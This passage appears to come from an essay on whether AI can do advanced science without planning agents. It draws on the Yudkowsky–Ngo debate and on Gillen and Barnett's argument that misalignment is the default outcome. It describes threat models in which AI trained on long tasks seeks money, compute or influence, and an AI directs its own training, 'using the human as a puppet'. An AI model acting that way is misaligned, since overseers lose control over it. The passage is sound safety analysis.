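Anthropic's researchers hope better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train models that can evaluate such tasks. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered alignment failure into a full evaluation. This would automate much of the work of building the evaluator, but somebody would first have to read those transcripts and recognise that the model had done something wrong.

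## What the pattern shows about planning and goals

Much research lacks an evaluator, and people did most of the work of building the ones that exist. Neither fact shows that advanced science needs an AI that plans. Showing that would take a further argument that links solving hard problems to choosing actions by their predicted outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated this link in September 2021, in written conversations hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

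### Yudkowsky on plans that work

Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches. One function turns an input into a result, another scores the result, and the task is to find an input that scores highly. FunSearch fits this description exactly, with a priority function as the input, a cap set as the result and its size as the score. But in FunSearch a short program computes the result. When the task is to cure a disease, the result depends on how the world responds, and the system has to predict that. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

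1. Of all the possible courses of action, very few solve a hard real-world problem.
2. To find one, something has to search for courses of action whose outcomes score well.
3. The search produces a plan that steers events towards an outcome, whoever carries it out.
4. A system that can find such plans therefore has most of what a dangerous agent needs, even if it only writes them down.

Ngo asked about a system that only describes what would work in a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner makes sense and might be somewhat safer, but said it becomes an agent if someone gives it the real situation and connects its output to something that acts, which might take one line of code. He also didn't think it would help much if people carried out the plan. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes little difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory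 or a person retypes it into an email. He said that what matters is "the work you're trying to do", rather than how a system does it.

He claimed that the first systems able to do such work, built with existing methods, would probably plan, but not that every capable system must. "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space," he told Ngo. AlphaFold is no counterexample to his claim. In the debate he even said that if designing nanomachines took the same kind of thinking as protein folding, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, though he doubted that it did.

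Yudkowsky also gave three reasons why science is more dangerous to automate than theorem proving. People have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to devise experiments. Devising an experiment is a form of planning, because it involves looking for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between hypotheses. He placed systems that only analyse data other people collected somewhere between mathematics and active science. AlphaFold belongs there, and so would Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

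### Ngo on science without power-seeking

Ngo set out his case in a document that Yudkowsky annotated, published as Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Together with the conversations, it gives this argument:

1. Chess, Go and protein folding all fell to systems far less general than people had expected.
2. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and status, and hardly at all for science. Developers can train AI on science directly.
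3. An agent that seeks power needs long-term memory, lasting motivation and an understanding of its own situation. A system is unlikely to acquire these unless its training rewards them.
4. There will therefore probably be a period when AI is far better than people at science but not at gaining power.

Yudkowsky replied that the same abilities serve both purposes. Someone could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, but the first good driver that training finds will be able to drive both. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the brains that evolved as a result later enabled humans to build nuclear power stations.

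Ngo later argued that the argument about curing cancer keeps the same form if the goal is instead winning at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a company or taking over the galaxy. It plainly fails for chess, so anyone who applies it to cancer has to explain the difference. One reply he received was that chess and the Riemann hypothesis are isolated from the real world. Isolation also lets a computer check answers quickly and exactly, so this reply separates the tasks in roughly the same way as the argument about evaluators.

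The Riemann proof does little to decide between them. Williams asks whether it is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but he objected to the idea that a similar machine could design nanomachinery.

Ngo's third premise has held up less well. He imagined a system that does good science for hours or days and then loses track of what it is doing. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a group of about 10,000 agents took roughly 88 hours to produce the company's result on the equations of fluid flow. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. At least as a group, they had both the mathematical skill and the ability to stay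 on task for several days. This doesn't show that they were good at gaining power, or inclined to try.

The period Ngo hoped for might also be short. *The Problem*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, likewise predicts that weaker systems will be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. But it argues that progress is unlikely to pause for long near the level of the best human scientists, partly because developers can add computing power much more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain.

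### Unforeseen obstacles

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, try to derive planning from the nature of large research projects. They have in mind work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project:

1. People can specify such a project only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps. For cancer, the outcome might be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.
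2. The project will run into many different obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. A system can't store a response to every possible obstacle, so it has to work out responses as it goes.
4. To do that, it needs some way to recognise which actions lead to the outcome.
5. Its behaviour will therefore resemble that of someone choosing actions to reach the outcome, at least approximately.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan written in advance would have to cover $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. A researcher who decides what to do after each result makes only 20 decisions.

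Gillen and Barnett call a goal consequentialist if actions affect success only through the state of the world they lead to. If $A$ stands for the actions, $S$ for the later state and $G$ for success, then

$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S).$$

A cancer treatment meets this condition because whether it works does not depend on how researchers found it. The condition fails for an instruction to follow a recipe exactly, since success there means performing the steps.

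FunSearch's scoring program also meets the condition, since it scores only the finished cap set, not how the search found it. An outcome-based score therefore doesn't make a system an agent. FunSearch could avoid planning because it faced one narrow kind of problem and people had given it a way to recognise good answers. Where people can't supply an evaluator, the system needs a substitute, and Gillen and Barnett's fourth step suggests this would be its own prediction of where each action leads. This is the best reason to think that a missing evaluator creates a need for planning.

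The reasoning still has a gap, because one system could predict where actions lead while a person chose which to take. In a later review of the essay, Gillen wrote that he now emphasises the need for true beliefs about the world rather than for certain kinds of goal. He thinks the two amount to the same thing, but the case for Scientist AI depends on their being different.

The argument is also about an AI that does nearly all of a very large project. Gillen and Barnett accept that an AI could be safe and useful at smaller tasks, such as writing fairly simple code.

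### Whether checkable results just attract more notice

Step 1 of the argument is that nearly every celebrated result from a non-agentic system had a cheap, reliable evaluator. But results become famous partly because people can check them, so this pattern could appear even if evaluators made no difference to what AI can do. Suppose AI produced 100 important results in fields with good evaluators and 100 in fields without them, and people soon recognised 90 of the checkable results but only 10 of the others. Then 90% of the celebrated results would come from fields with good evaluators, even though AI had done equally well in both.

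This explains why a famous result has been validated in some way, but not why the evaluator was part of the search or the training. One check of the final cap set would have been enough to make FunSearch's discovery famous, but the search needed a score for each of about a million programs. CASP's blind tests established AlphaFold's reputation, but the network was trained on other measured structures.

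Researchers can also reduce the bias by counting every attempt. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean, had a much lower success rate. According to *AI solves nine Erdős problems, proves 44 conjectures*, the system solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

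Lean could have checked a proof of any of those 845 statements, so an exact evaluator is far from enough for success. The successes clustered in areas that Lean's library already covered well, which suggests that people's earlier work helped the search as well as the checking. But neither set shows how much worse the systems would have done without an evaluator, because neither includes such problems. The poor predictions for RNA at CASP16 come closer to that comparison, because measured RNA structures are scarce, although RNA may also be harder to predict. Selection therefore makes the case for step 1 look stronger than it is, but doesn't account for all of the evidence.

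### Agents need evaluators too

According to Step 4, AlphaFold and similar systems are weak evidence about whether research can do without agents. This matters less where agents depend on evaluators just as heavily, as they often do. In AlphaProof Nexus, an agent uses language models to propose proof strategies and Lean to check each step, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem, as The Brief (2026) reports. After OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution, another of the company's models spent 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean.

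Gillen and Barnett recognise the same limit in training. They expect that developers can train a misaligned AI to do useful research mainly where people can check the final answer, such as a proof or an algorithm for a precisely specified task. Choosing a research direction involves many small decisions that are hard to verify. If agents also fail at such work, AlphaFold's need for an evaluator is no reason to expect agents to do better without one.

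The best reply is that evaluators score different things. A check on a finished answer rewards whatever process produced it, which may be a single prediction. A score that depends on months of activity in the world can also reward a system for acquiring money, computing power or influence along the way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes much of the danger to this second kind of training, on the outcomes of long tasks that involve influencing the world. Its author had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance that enough training of this kind would prove catastrophic.

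Training AI on long tasks requires evaluators that are slow and hard to build. Ngo argued in 2021 that this would delay such training, because real-world feedback takes a long time and rich artificial environments are difficult to create. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. In programming, the evidence since then supports Yudkowsky, because an agent has built more than 800,000 training tasks, though it started from repairs that people had already made. There is no comparable shortcut in biology, where a trial of a drug's long-term effects still takes years.

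The objection therefore weakens step 4 considerably. Other systems need an evaluator too, so anyone who expects agents to succeed where AlphaFold could not must point to something else that agents can do. One candidate is running a small experiment and learning from its failure before anyone has scored the final result. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did this, but still worked towards a score that people had designed.

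### People can keep building the evaluators

People are already agents, so they could keep choosing questions and building evaluators while non-agentic tools did the searching. This limits what follows from step 4, because research as a whole may need agents without needing artificial ones.

The 67 problems show how productive this arrangement can be. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have gotten any one of the results with a few months' work. The four authors used the tool to work across several areas of mathematics, but it did not choose any of the problems.

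Gillen and Barnett's reply concerns speed. They imagine an assistant that does four hours' worth of research almost instantly and then waits for instructions. To make research 30 times faster, it would have to produce 360 hours of work during one researcher's 12-hour day, in 90 pieces. The researcher would have eight minutes to understand each piece and set the next task. More generally, a speed-up of $k$ leaves $240/k$ minutes per piece:

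| Speed-up | Time to review four hours of work |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 hours |
| 5 times | 48 minutes |
| 10 times | 24 minutes |
| 30 times | 8 minutes |

They add that the assistant would have to remember what it had learned, or it would spend each four-hour period catching up. But an assistant that remembers can also plan across periods, so the four-hour limit no longer restrains it.

The share of the work that people still do also limits how much research can speed up. If people do a share $h$ of the work at their old speed, research can become at most $1/h$ times faster, even if everything else takes no time. If they do 10%, the speed-up is at most tenfold, and a thirtyfold speed-up requires them to do no more than about 3%.

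The share of the work left to people can be very small when the evaluator is exact. Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that experts still had to confirm what theorem the Lean code for the Riemann proof proved. The statement they had to read was short, however. People would slow the work down much more in fields where judging a result takes as long as producing it.

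Gillen and Barnett's reply succeeds only if society needs a very large speed-up in research. They think it does, because a less careful competitor could otherwise build a dangerous system first. Someone who would accept research going five times faster, as Keep The Future Human might, has little reason to give up the division of labour.

### Where the planning takes place

Yudkowsky and Ngo also discussed where planning happens in a cat. The visual cortex recognises a mouse, apparently without searching for ways to catch it, while the whole cat does search. Yudkowsky remarked that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. AlphaFold resembles the visual cortex in that it predicts protein structures, while biologists decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions. The planning belongs to the biologists and the program together.

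This weakens step 3, which describes building an evaluator as agentic work, because that description could fit a laboratory as a whole without fitting any AI system in it. The consequentialism claim also becomes ambiguous, because advanced science might always involve planning somewhere without ever requiring an AI system to do it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, offered what amounts to a reply in his summary of the debate. On his reading of Yudkowsky, the plan itself is consequentialist, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If people and an AI keep revising a plan together and it works despite setbacks, they are steering events towards an outcome just as an autonomous agent would. The people may contribute very little. Gillen and Barnett describe someone who trains an AI in whatever skills it asks for, without understanding why it needs them. In effect the AI directs its own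 learning, "using the human as a puppet".

Whether people share in the planning depends on who makes the choices that decide the result, and on whether anyone understands a proposal well enough to reject it. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, both partners made important choices. Alpöge guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI decided to try its model on a list of open problems and gave the agents their tools, and the agents found the solution.

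Claude went a step further with its smaller result on the zeta function, because it had some part in deciding that the result was worth reporting. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis at the time, but it offered to write up the smaller result anyway. The objection describes AlphaFold well, but it applies less and less to the systems that now produce the most striking mathematics.

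### Observations that would favour each side

Most existing results fit several of these positions. The following observations would do more to separate them:

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A non-agentic system succeeds in a field that had no evaluator, and specialists confirm the result by a test they chose beforehand | Science without planning systems |
| The same language model solves as many open problems in a fixed loop as it does when it chooses its own steps | Science without planning systems |
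| Agents build an evaluator for a new field, outsiders confirm that its high scores go to good answers, and fixed loops with the same model and budget fail | The claim that building evaluators needs an agent |
| People with non-agentic tools keep pace with autonomous agents in the same field | The division of labour |
| Training on science alone also makes a system much better at acquiring resources in controlled tests | Yudkowsky's view that the abilities are closely linked |
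| Scientific ability rises for years while the ability to acquire resources lags far behind | Ngo's view that they can come apart |

Researchers would have to choose the problems in advance and publish the failures, or the bias towards checkable successes would return. The comparison with a fixed loop is equally important, because an agent's success alone would not show that the work needs an agent.

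Outside confirmation matters because an agent can test its evaluator on answers that share its mistakes, as the models in *VerifierBench* did. Confirming a new concept might take decades. A field with slow but definite outcomes would give an earlier answer. For example, an agent could design a laboratory test for a disease that has no good one, and publish the test's scores for a set of drugs before their clinical trials began. The trials would then show whether the high-scoring drugs helped patients more than the low-scoring ones.
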